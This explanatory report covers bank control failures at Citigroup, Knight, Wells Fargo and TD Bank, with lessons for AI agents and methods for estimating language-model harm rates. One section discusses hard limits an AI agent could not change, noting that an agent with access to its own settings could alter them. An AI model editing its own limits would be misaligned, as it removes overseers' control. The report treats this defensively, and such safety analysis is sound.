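| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrides those that allow it, then confirms a remaining total of $196 billion |
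| 08:56:40 | Selling begins. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about large orders appear on the monitoring desk's system, and the desk does not escalate them |
| By about 09:02 | An index of European shares outside the UK has fallen just over 4% |
| 09:07 | The trader looks at a risk screen and sees that the bank is $800 million short, when it should be more than $1 billion long |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
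| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the first about the orders. It gets no reply and follows up four hours later |

(At the index price of $7,684.40, 58 million units come to about $446 billion, slightly more than the figure in the notices.)

The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down and the system had substituted −1 for the price, so the field showed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

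The same missing data made another safeguard ineffective. The order system had a soft limit of $100 million on a basket's total value, or "wave notional", above which it showed a warning that the user could override. The warning appeared, but it read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". According to the PRA, it was at the bottom of the 711 messages.

### How $444 billion became $1.4 billion

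Several controls did work:

| Stage | Orders | Value | Could the trader override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion | – |
| Blocked by hard limits on single orders | 58 | $248 billion | No |
| Not accepted by the trading system because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion | No |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion | No, but monitoring staff could release them |
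| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion | – |

The subtraction gives $26 billion rather than $24.6 billion, probably because the lower figure excludes the $1.4 billion the bank had already sold.

These controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, but the orders that could still be executed were worth more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell.

The hard limits applied to single stocks, at $2 billion each, so they would have allowed a basket of 349 stocks to reach $698 billion. Citigroup's London desk had no hard limit on the total, but, like Knight, Citigroup already had the control it needed in another part of the business. Its New York desk had used a limit on the total since May 2013, set at $4 billion when the London error occurred, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have blocked the whole basket. A rule against orders larger than 95% of a stock's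 average daily trading volume would also have blocked it, but Citigroup applied that rule only to orders that took a different route to market.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The orders ran for 13 minutes and 50 seconds, so the average loss was about $3.5 million a minute. At that rate, it had lost $36 million by the time the trader looked at the risk screen at 09:07, and it lost another $12 million in the three and a half minutes it took to find and cancel the order. If the monitoring desk had responded to the 284 alerts and had the order cancelled by 08:58, the loss at that rate would have been under $5 million. That estimate is probably too low, because share prices fell most steeply in the first few minutes.

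The bank was also fortunate that the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day to get a price close to the average. The algorithm was meant to reduce trading costs, but it also slowed the mistaken sales. The bank lost about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold. If nobody had noticed the error and the remaining $24.6 billion had sold at the same percentage loss, the bank would have lost roughly $840 million more.

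The fines came to £61.6 million in total, more than the trading loss. The PRA's fine also covered weaknesses in trading controls going back to 2018. In August 2020, Citigroup's own auditors reported that nobody in the region checked whether traders were right to override soft limits in this order system.

A May 2021 incident at Citigroup resembled Knight's even more closely. A fault in the bank's order router made it send about 600 orders a second in a single stock, and it sent more than a million before staff stopped it, 18 minutes after the exchange spotted the problem. Four months earlier, technicians had switched off a check they thought was redundant, and because of a software bug, this also switched off the router's check for duplicate orders. Citigroup's monitoring team saw nothing unusual because its alerts came from the check that was no longer running.

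### Hard limits and kill switches in the rules

When Knight's router failed, the US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, had been in force for about a year. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders before they reach the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) shows why checks after the trade are too late, using the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If it takes two minutes for anyone to notice, the algorithm will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

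The controls must be able to block two kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker as a whole over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that look like mistakes, because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier ones

With narrow exceptions, the broker must have sole control over these limits, even when the orders come from a customer's own software. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule lets the broker set the level of each limit. It does not mention a kill switch, but the SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt its router when it behaved abnormally.

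Knight had reviewed its controls under this rule and concluded that it complied. Its staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, a method that can't find a missing control. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The EU's requirements are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to limit the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages it sends to an exchange. The firm must also have a throttle that disables the system after a strategy has repeated a set number of times, until a designated person turns it back on. Knight's router had no comparable control. If a throttle had cut off each of the 212 customer orders after 1,000 trades, Knight would have made about 5% of the trades it did. If its losses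 had fallen in proportion, it would have lost about $24 million.

The regulation also requires "kill functionality", or a kill switch. The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, adds in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm with several trading systems can use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders.

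A kill switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it. The regulation therefore requires alerts within five seconds of an event and a person, independent of the trader, who can act on them or challenge the trader. Citigroup's alerts on 2 May arrived almost immediately, and the trader could cancel the orders. The delay came from the monitoring staff, who were covering for another desk and did not at first connect the falling market with their own bank.

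In February 2026, ESMA published non-binding guidance for national supervisors on applying these rules, including considerations for firms that use AI in algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026).

### What a limit costs

A limit that is too low can lose a firm money by blocking valid trades. Citigroup's trader was trying to offset an exposure of about $1.1 billion. If a limit had blocked a valid order for that amount, and the market had fallen by 1% before someone released the order, the bank would have lost about $11 million.

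Valid orders also look more like errors when markets are volatile, which is when firms most need to trade. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic caused much larger swings in share prices. The increase was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for over two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA found that a 5% threshold would have significantly reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold within days. An expiry date on the increase would have avoided the problem, because someone would have had to justify keeping it.

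Kill switches have drawbacks too. Knight's router carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have left many customers with unfilled orders. A large firm's sudden withdrawal can also disturb prices across the market, so the European Commission requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. A kill switch also doesn't undo trades already made. If Knight had stopped after five minutes, it would still have had to sell whatever it had bought by then.

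The EU rules allow a firm to submit an order that its limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management department has to verify the request, and a designated person has to authorise it. This is slower than clicking through a pop-up, but firms should rarely need to do it if the limit is set at the right level.

A limit meant to stop rare disasters can be quite loose. New York's $4 billion limit was 69 times the size of the basket that the London trader meant to sell, so it would seldom have obstructed ordinary business, yet the erroneous basket was 111 times the limit. An order with one extra zero, for $580 million, would have stayed under the limit and triggered only soft warnings. To catch errors of that size, a firm has to rely on people reading the warnings, and they are unlikely to read a list of 711.

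### What carries over to AI agents

An AI agent that can make payments or place trades shares the features that made these errors expensive. It works faster than people can follow, can repeat a mistake many times, and has the authority to act without asking. The controls that would have worked at Knight and Citigroup did not require anyone to understand the fault. A limit on the firm's total position would have stopped Knight's router whether the cause was old code, a bad update or an AI model's misjudgment of the market.

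The two cases also suggest how to design such a limit. It should apply at the last point before an action leaves the firm, since Knight's earlier checks could not catch an error that arose after them. It should cover the total as well as each action, because many permitted actions can add up to a disaster. The people or systems it restrains should not be able to change it. At Citigroup, traders on another desk changed a maximum trade size about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, and 31 of those changes were increases. An AI agent with access to its own settings could make as many changes in an afternoon. An alarm should also not depend on the same component as the control it monitors, as the 2021 incident showed.

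Other lessons from these errors apply less well to AI agents. Knight's fault was repeatable, because the flag would have started the same code on that server every time. A second technician could have found it by comparing the eight servers. An agent built on a language model may handle an instruction correctly a thousand times and then fail when the wording changes slightly, so there may be no single defect to find. Its mistakes may also look normal. Knight's router sent millions of nearly identical orders and Citigroup's basket was conspicuously large, but an agent could send one payment of an ordinary size to the wrong account.

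Mistaken payments are also harder to recover from than mistaken trades. Knight and Citigroup could trade out of their positions, and they lost about 7% and 3.4% of the amounts involved. A bank that sends a payment to the wrong account can lose all of it. To keep the potential loss the same, the bank would need a payment limit roughly 15 to 30 times lower than the equivalent trading limit, and a lower limit will block more valid payments.

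Detection time also matters less when a single action causes the whole loss. Knight's loss built up over 45 minutes, so stopping it a minute sooner would have saved millions. The payments assistant in the earlier example loses its £30 million in one payment. If that payment is final within seconds, only a check before it leaves the bank can prevent the loss, because a kill switch would stop only later payments.

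## Errors that stayed hidden for years at Wells Fargo and TD Bank

The errors at Knight and Citigroup moved prices and created huge positions, so somebody was bound to notice them within the hour. Other severe failures don't affect anything a bank routinely monitors. Between 2010 and 2018, a miscalculation in Wells Fargo's mortgage software led the bank to deny help to about 870 customers who qualified for it, by the bank's own count. About 545 of them lost their homes. TD Bank's US business left 92% of its transactions out of its automated checks for money laundering from January 2018 to April 2024. It agreed in October 2024 to pay $3.1 billion to four US agencies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024).

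Wells Fargo's automated tool applied fixed formulas and TD Bank's applied fixed rules, and neither learned from data. But many banks now use machine learning for similar work, and the usual ways of monitoring a learned model would have missed both failures.

### How a wrong fee cost people their homes

A loan modification changes the terms of a mortgage, for example by lowering the interest rate, so that a borrower in difficulty can keep the home. Wells Fargo used a software tool to work out which borrowers qualified under the rules of federal housing programmes and of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The tool overstated the attorneys' fees for foreclosure that were included in the calculation.

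Suppose a programme adds unpaid fees to the loan and allows a modification only if the new monthly payment is $1,000 or less. If the software overstates the fees by $3,000 on a 30-year loan at 4%, the monthly payment rises by about $14. A borrower whose payment should be $990 would then be refused because it comes out at $1,004, but a borrower whose payment should be $800 would still qualify. An error that affects every file can therefore change only the few decisions near the cut-off.

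Wells Fargo stated in a November 2018 securities filing that customers never had to pay the overstated fees. (*Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* (2018), a page by lawyers suing the bank, reprints the passage.) Because borrowers were not charged these fees, none of them could spot the error on a statement.

The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, shows how long Wells Fargo had known about the problem. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings. The table combines information from the order and the bank's filings.

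| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2010 | Start of the period in which the bank later found errors |
| Late 2013 | The bank learns of the problem, reviews it and concludes that it has not kept borrowers from getting modifications |
| October 2015 | The bank corrects the calculation, by its own later account |
| March 2018 | The bank finds that it is still failing to offer some borrowers modifications |
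| April 2018 | New controls take effect |
| August 2018 | The bank discloses about 625 affected customers and 400 foreclosures |
| November 2018 | It raises the figures to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures |
| December 2022 | The CFPB puts the number of affected accounts at about 3,200 |

An internal review led to the August 2018 disclosure, according to Fortune's *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes* (2018). The bank had set aside $8 million for those customers, or about $12,800 each, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*. The wider count came three months later, after what Fortune (2018) described as a "calculation error" over eight years. By the time of the CFPB's order, the cost had reached $77.2 million, or about $24,000 an account. The CFPB counted every account with an incorrect outcome, which may be a broader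 category than the bank's, but the bank's first estimate of the cost was still too low by a factor of almost ten.

### Why the error lasted

The 2013 review was the best chance to stop the error early. The order does not explain how the bank reached its conclusion, but a small sample could easily have supported it. If the wrong fee changed one decision in 200, a reviewer who reworked 50 files would have had a 78% chance of finding no changed decision (0.995^50), even though the fee itself would have been wrong in many of those files. Fixing the wrong input and retesting would have been safer, whether or not the sample showed any harm.

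The repair also failed, and the bank didn't discover that the problem was still there until more than four years after first finding it. The bank could have tested the repair directly by rerunning old applications through the corrected tool and comparing the results with fees calculated by hand.

Wrongly refused loan modifications are also hard to detect. A bad loan shows up in the bank's records when the borrower defaults, but after a wrongful refusal nobody finds out whether the borrower would have kept up the new payments. The borrower falls further behind, the bank forecloses, and the file looks like that of someone who could not afford the house.

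The order describes a smaller error of the same kind. From July 2013 to September 2018, Wells Fargo wrongly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead and so did not consider them for a type of loan modification that needed no application. That is about three people a month at one of the largest US banks, too few to change any average noticeably. A search for "deceased" customers who had recently phoned or made a payment might have found some of them.

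### What TD Bank left unmonitored

US banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Large banks use software to compare transactions with a set of rules, called scenarios. A match produces an alert, and an analyst decides whether to investigate.

TD Bank had about 40 monitoring scenarios in the US, but it did not run most transactions through them. The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as part of its guilty plea, dates the limits on monitoring to as early as 2008. From about 2011 the bank did not monitor domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries payroll and bill payments), most cheques, or transfers between accounts at the bank. Between January 2018 and April 2024 it left 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion unmonitored.

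These figures imply that the bank monitored about 1.3 billion transactions worth $6.4 trillion. The average monitored transaction was about $5,000 and the average unmonitored one about $1,250, so the system concentrated on larger payments. That may have been a reasonable choice in 2008. The bank did not systematically review it in the following decade, even though in 2012 its staff raised the risk rating of clearing-house payments, largely because nobody was monitoring them.

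TD Bank counted some transactions as monitored even though its rules could hardly ever catch them. The bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in April 2017. In August 2020 it added Zelle payments to two monitoring scenarios written for wire transfers. These scenarios produced alerts when a personal customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But the bank capped a personal customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days, so almost nothing a customer could do on Zelle alone would trigger an alert. In July 2021 executives nevertheless told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main supervisor, that it was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. Customers sent more than $75 billion through the service in the period the case covered.

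In about 2011 the bank also switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and turn them back on. They stayed off until late 2022. One criminal network, which claimed to trade in gold and jewellery, deposited $122 million in cash in a single business account without triggering an automated alert. The old cash scenario would have produced about 161 alerts on that account. It would have produced another 271 on business accounts controlled by a second network, which moved about $470 million through the bank.

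TD Bank had also almost stopped testing whether its thresholds were too high. In this kind of test, analysts check whether any transactions just below a threshold deserved a report. If many did, the threshold should come down. From 2018 to 2022, the bank ran this test on one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

### Hidden from whom?

TD Bank's failure was not hidden in the way Wells Fargo's was. Its staff repeatedly pointed out the gaps and proposed new scenarios, and in 2021 the bank's technologists joked that criminals would consider it an "easy target". Better statistics alone would not have solved the problem, since managers turned down the proposals or postponed the work, often because of cost. Senior executives expected each department's budget to stay flat from year to year.

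According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), regular reports showed the boards that the investigations teams were in "red" status year after year because of backlogs. Those reports measured how quickly staff dealt with alerts, so they could not reveal transactions that had generated no alert. Internal auditors found outdated lists and overdue reviews of scenarios, but FinCEN concluded that the bank's independent testing had missed material gaps.

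Cutting coverage can even improve the success rate of alerts. Suppose a bank's scenarios produce 1,000 alerts a month and 50 lead to a report, a success rate of 5%. If the bank switches off a scenario that produces 200 alerts and four reports, the success rate rises to 5.75% (46 out of 800) and analysts have a fifth less work, but four suspicious customers a month go unreported. From 2014 to late 2022, TD Bank removed at least nine scenarios and added none.

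FinCEN found that TD Bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions. The penalties eventually came all at once and totaled $3.1 billion, of which the Department of Justice put its share at $1.8 billion. The total was about a third more than the bank's 2023 profit of $2.3 billion. This loss belongs with the client and business-practice losses that dominate the US loss records.

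### What standard monitoring measures

Banks check their models before and during use. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) divides this work into a review of the model's design and data, an analysis of its results, and continuing checks for change. Besides accuracy, two kinds of measure are common in the analysis of results and the continuing checks.

**Ranking power** is how well a model's scores separate good cases from bad. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. For a credit model, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen borrower who defaults. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

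**Input drift** is a change in the customers or data the model receives. Banks often measure it with the population stability index. An analyst sorts cases into bands by score or by an input such as income, and compares the share in each band now (p) with the share in an earlier period (q):

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

The sum runs over all the bands. A common rule of thumb is that a value below 0.1 means little has changed and a value above 0.25 should be investigated.

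| Measure | Why it would miss Wells Fargo's error | Why it would miss TD Bank's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A modification that the bank never made has no outcome | A transaction outside the system has no alert to mark right or wrong |
| Ranking power | A similar overstatement for everyone hardly changes the order of applicants | Excluded transactions have no score |
| Input drift | The error was already present in the earlier period | Excluded types of payment are missing from both periods |

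In the mortgage example above, a $14 increase for every applicant would not change their ranking, so the AUC would stay the same. But everyone between $986 and $1,000 would lose their modification.

A careful design review has a better chance of catching a wrong formula, because the reviewer compares the calculation with the programme's rules. Sudjianto and Zhang also want banks to start from what could go wrong and set a measurable limit for it, which would help with errors somebody has anticipated. At TD Bank, each scenario might have passed a design review, because the worst fault was in which transactions reached the scenarios.

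### A credit model that is wrong about 500 people

The three measures can also fail when all the data are available. Suppose a credit model makes a million lending decisions, and a later study establishes that 950,000 of the applicants would repay and 50,000 would default, and identifies each group. The model is right about everyone except 500 people who would have repaid. All 500 receive their whole year's income in one payment, which the model treats as eleven months without pay.

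| Applicants | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 500 | 99.95% |
| Paid monthly | 999,500 | 0 | 100% |
| Paid once a year | 500 | 500 | 0% |

If the model scores these 500 below every defaulter and ranks everyone else correctly, its AUC is

1 − 500 / 950,000 ≈ 0.9995

A drift index is no more informative. Suppose the scores originally fell into ten equal bands, and these 500 people then moved from one band to another, so that one band grew from 10% to 10.05% of applicants and the other shrank to 9.95%. The index would be about 0.000005, which is 1/20,000 of the level that would concern most banks.

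A random audit would probably miss the errors too. If auditors recheck 1,000 of the million decisions, they have a 61% chance (0.9995^1,000) of finding no error. If they instead recheck 20 decisions about people paid once a year, they will find errors in all 20.

Five hundred errors scattered at random would be a minor flaw, but they do more harm when they all fall on one group, because each member who applies again gets the same wrong answer and other lenders with similar software may refuse them too. The bank could also face a discrimination claim if most of the group shares a legally protected characteristic. One advantage of the concentration is that a single correction can fix every case.

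### Where subgroup testing runs out of data

Subgroup testing works in the example because the model gets every case in the subgroup wrong. A partial failure is much harder to detect. Suppose the model gets 2% of a group's cases wrong, forty times its overall error rate. The table shows what a test would find, using the earlier formula for clean tests.

| Members of the group tested | Expected errors | Chance of finding none | Highest error rate a clean test leaves possible |
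|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.004% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 36% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | 26% |

The last column uses 95% confidence. With 50 people, the bank would miss the problem more than a third of the time, and a clean result would still be compatible with an error rate of 6%. Collecting more cases takes time. By its own figures, Wells Fargo wrongly turned away about nine customers a month, so a test that needed 500 such cases would have taken more than four years.

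The number of possible groups also makes testing difficult. If a bank records ten characteristics with four values each, combining three characteristics at a time gives 7,680 groups. Testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 384 false alarms even if the model treated every group equally well. A stricter level reduces the false alarms but makes small groups even harder to assess. It therefore makes sense to test groups where the bank has a specific reason to expect trouble, such as an unusual pattern of income or a separate path through the software, and to check the rest only for very large failures.

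A bank also has to record the characteristic that defines the group. Tests by age, sex or region might have found nothing at Wells Fargo, where the people at risk were borrowers in foreclosure whose figures were close to a cut-off. The bank also needs correct answers to compare its decisions with. If it had checked them against a second calculation that used the same wrong fee from the same table, every group would have scored 100%.

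### How data cleaning can remove the rare cases

Learned models bring an extra risk because analysts usually clean the data before training and testing, and standard cleaning methods can remove the people or losses that matter most for rare, extreme outcomes.

Sudjianto and Zhang list several of these methods. An analyst may delete records with missing values if they are a small proportion of the data, or fill the gaps with an average. The 500 applicants in the example are 0.05% of the total, which is small by almost any standard. If their monthly income appeared as missing rather than zero, deleting their records would raise the model's measured accuracy to 100%. Filling the gaps with the average income would also hide the problem, because the model would be tested on made-up incomes for those 500 applicants.

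Extreme values raise the same issue. A common method flags any value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. The interquartile range is the distance between the values a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the sorted list. On a bell curve, this method flags well under 1% of cases. On the heavy-tailed Pareto curve with a = 1.2, it flags about 12% of losses, which together make up about 70% of the money lost. An analyst who excluded them would train and test a model on losses that make up only about 30% of the money.

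Sudjianto and Zhang recommend that someone look at each outlier in context and decide whether it is a mistake or a genuine case, rather than removing outliers automatically. That is sound advice, but a bank can go further by keeping everything it removes in a separate file and running the finished model on that file too. The results will be poor in places, but they will show who would be affected if such cases came up when the model was in use.

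### Checking what the system does not see

Finding the gap at TD Bank required comparing the monitoring system with the bank's ledger, which records every transaction. A coverage check lists the number and value of each type of payment, then divides the amount that reached the monitoring system by the total. At TD Bank, 8% of transactions by number and 26% by value reached the system.

Coverage limits what any model can achieve. If suspicious money had been spread evenly across all payments by value, a system that caught 90% of what it saw would have caught

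0.26 × 0.90 ≈ 23%

The true figure could easily be lower because criminals look for the gaps. The leader of the $470 million network, who had tried many banks, told investigators that TD Bank had by far the most permissive policies. Cash withdrawals from TD Bank accounts at machines in Colombia, another known sign of laundering, rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. The bank's managers acknowledged that this business was moving to them because of other banks' safeguards.

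A coverage check should also establish that each rule can trigger an alert. For Zelle, a tester could have taken the largest pattern of payments the service allowed, run it through a copy of the system, and looked for an alert. This is a simple seeded test, in which someone slips a known bad case into normal work to see whether it is caught. The test would have needed only an afternoon to expose the mismatch between the five-day thresholds and the 30-day cap.

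Banks cannot realistically monitor every transaction. If TD Bank had applied its monitoring scenarios to all transactions and the alert rate had stayed the same, it would have had about twelve times as many alerts, and too many alerts can make reviewers less effective. Many of the excluded payments were low-risk. A bank can exclude such payments, but each exclusion needs a written reason, a named owner and an expiry date.

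Sampling the excluded payments is of limited help. If investigators examined 3,000 of them at random and found nothing suspicious, the rule of three would put the suspicious share below 0.1%. TD Bank had about 2.3 billion unmonitored transactions a year, so as many as 2.3 million of those could still be suspicious. Samples aimed at riskier patterns, such as money that leaves an account within hours of arriving, would find more suspicious payments but could not be used to estimate the share among all excluded payments.

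TD Bank's specialists would have learned little from a coverage check. Its value would have been in the reports to the boards and the OCC, because a coverage figure of 8% is harder to ignore than an assurance that monitoring exists.

### Recalculating a sample independently

The strongest check for an error like Wells Fargo's is for someone outside the team to redo a sample of decisions from the original documents. That person should use the programme's published rules and the actual fee limits, and take no figures from the software.

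How large the sample must be depends on what the checker compares. If the error changes one decision in 200, the rule of three gives

n ≈ 3 / 0.005 = 600

The bank would need to rework 600 files to have a 95% chance of finding one wrong decision. But if the fee is wrong in half the files, a checker who compares the fee itself needs only five files for a 97% chance of finding a mistake (1 − 0.5^5). Comparing intermediate figures such as the fee takes far less work, and it can find the fault before anyone loses a home because of it.

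The bank can also choose to recheck the files where an error would matter most. In the earlier example, those are refusals just above the $1,000 limit, followed by any refusal about to lead to a foreclosure. Foreclosure usually takes months, which leaves time for a second calculation. That calculation costs little compared with the average of $24,000 per account that Wells Fargo later paid.

Recalculation can miss an error when two people misread an ambiguous rule in the same way. It also suits a formula better than a learned model, which has no published rule to work from. An independent team can check a learned credit model's inputs and build a second model to see where the two disagree, but a disagreement does not show which one is right.

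### Complaints, appeals and staff reports

People affected by an error often notice it before it shows up in the bank's own measures. The CFPB thanked members of the public whose complaints had helped it detect some of the violations in the Wells Fargo case, which covered car loans and deposit accounts as well as mortgages. It did not say that complaints had uncovered the mortgage error.

Counting complaints would probably not have been enough. If one in ten of the 870 customers had complained about the refusal, the bank would have received less than one such complaint a month. Sorting complaints by the harm they allege would work better. One credible claim of a wrongful foreclosure should start a recalculation, while complaints about late statements can wait until there is a trend.

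Appeals are more useful because they reopen the decision. But a reviewer who enters the same data into the same tool will repeat the mistake, so an appeal works as a check only if the reviewer starts from the documents. When an appeal succeeds, the bank should look for the same fault in other files.

Complaints also help only if someone acts on them. Until October 2016, Wells Fargo usually responded to a suspected fraudulent deposit by freezing all of the customer's accounts, relying largely on an automated filter that the CFPB called faulty. More than a million customers lost access to their money, for at least two weeks on average. The practice lasted more than five years, even though the harm was obvious to every customer affected.

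Customers rarely complain about money laundering, so a bank has to rely more on its own staff to detect it. TD Bank's branch employees saw the leader of the $470 million network bring in huge amounts of cash and deposit it in other people's accounts. When one asked how this was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Some filed internal reports. The team that handled them was understaffed, and in August 2020 a manager approved a procedure for telling branches that they didn't need to report certain customers again unless the activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the risk.

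A separate monthly report had already flagged two of the network's companies in February 2020 for buying $8.5 million of bank cheques, nearly all with cash. The report went to only one executive, who did not read it closely because she assumed others were receiving it too. Requiring a second recipient to reply by a set date would have added a safeguard with little extra work.

When internal reports fail, a bank may learn of the problem only from the police or a regulator. The supposed jewellery traders had moved nearly $120 million of an eventual $123 million through TD Bank by the time law enforcement contacted it in April 2022. Until then, the bank had filed no suspicious activity report on them.

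## Experiments that estimate how often language models fail badly

Wells Fargo and TD Bank learned the size of their errors only after their systems had been in use for years. Researchers have begun to make estimates before release of how often language models will fail, using methods from physics, engineering and finance. Their experiments mostly count harmful answers to harmful requests rather than misdirected payments, so banks can apply the methods more easily than the results.

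### Why a model can pass a test and fail in use

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. A test that asks such a question only once will nearly always get the safe answer.

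Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much such a test misses. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with publicly downloadable weights (the learned numbers that define a model). One request asks for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. The researchers first generated one answer per request by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers per request at random. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

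| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

On the first test, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to only five requests. It failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each model gave few answers per request, but on more when each gave 1,000. A buyer who relied on a short test could therefore have picked the worse model.

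Some of the increase may come from the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even when the model never fails. But the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so an error rate that is the same for every model can't explain most of the 74%.

In use, a model also receives far more questions than in any test. If a payments assistant fails once in 10,000 requests, it has a 90% chance of getting through a test of 1,000 without a failure. At that rate, it will still fail about 100 times in a month with a million requests. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that directly measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of a tenth of that rate, takes about 10 million plain tests.

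### Drawing answers from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by drawing answers from a second model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be the chance that the real model gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The chance of harm is a sum over all possible answers:

P(harm) = Σ p(x) × h(x)

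Let q(x) be the chance that the second model gives the same answer. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P(harm) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The sum is now an average over the second model's answers, in which each harmful answer counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x). If the second model gives k answers, x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

P(harm) ≈ (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

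If the second model gives a harmful answer 500 times as often as the real model does, each occurrence counts as 1/500 of an answer. The estimate is correct on average as long as the second model can give every harmful answer that the real model can.

Suppose an assistant has to pay an invoice and can make two mistakes. It might pay twice, or pay into an account that the supplier has closed.

| | Pays twice | Pays the old account |
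|---|---|---|
| Chance with the real assistant, p | 0.00002 | 0.00008 |
| Chance with the second model, q | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Weight, p/q | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Expected number in 1,000 draws | 50 | 200 |

The estimate is 250 × 0.0004 / 1,000 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. Chance would typically move it by about 5%. A tester would need more than 3 million draws from the real assistant to get the same precision.

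The saving depends on the second model making the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the second model instead pays twice in 25% of draws but uses the old account in only 0.01%. The weights become 0.00008 for a double payment and 0.8 for a payment to the old account. In about nine out of ten runs of 1,000 draws, no payment goes to the old account, and the estimate is about 0.00002, which is 80% too low. When one such payment occurs, the estimate is about 0.00082, roughly eight times the true rate. The estimate is still right on average over many runs, but a bank that runs the test once will get a figure that is far off.

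Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach similar estimates. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000. The reduction is much smaller than in the invoice example because a model can phrase a harmful answer in many ways, and the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 50.

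### How far these estimates hold up

Angell and colleagues checked their method against 10,000 plain samples per request, which is too few to confirm the lowest estimates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 suggest a rate of 1 in 1,000, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples include no harmful answer. Some of the published estimates are below one in a billion, and the experiment could not show whether they are right.

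An independent team, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), got worse results with the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They ran it on three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples each, and the average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Their own method, which copies half-written answers that appear likely to become harmful and drops some of the others, was off by 14%, 16% and 26%.

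That comparison may be unfair to the older method. In the first category, only 2.34% of its samples were harmful, slightly below the 2.59% for Llama-3.1-8B alone. Importance sampling can hardly help if the second model fails no more often than the first. The retest may therefore mainly show that the method is hard to set up, which would matter to a bank without specialists.

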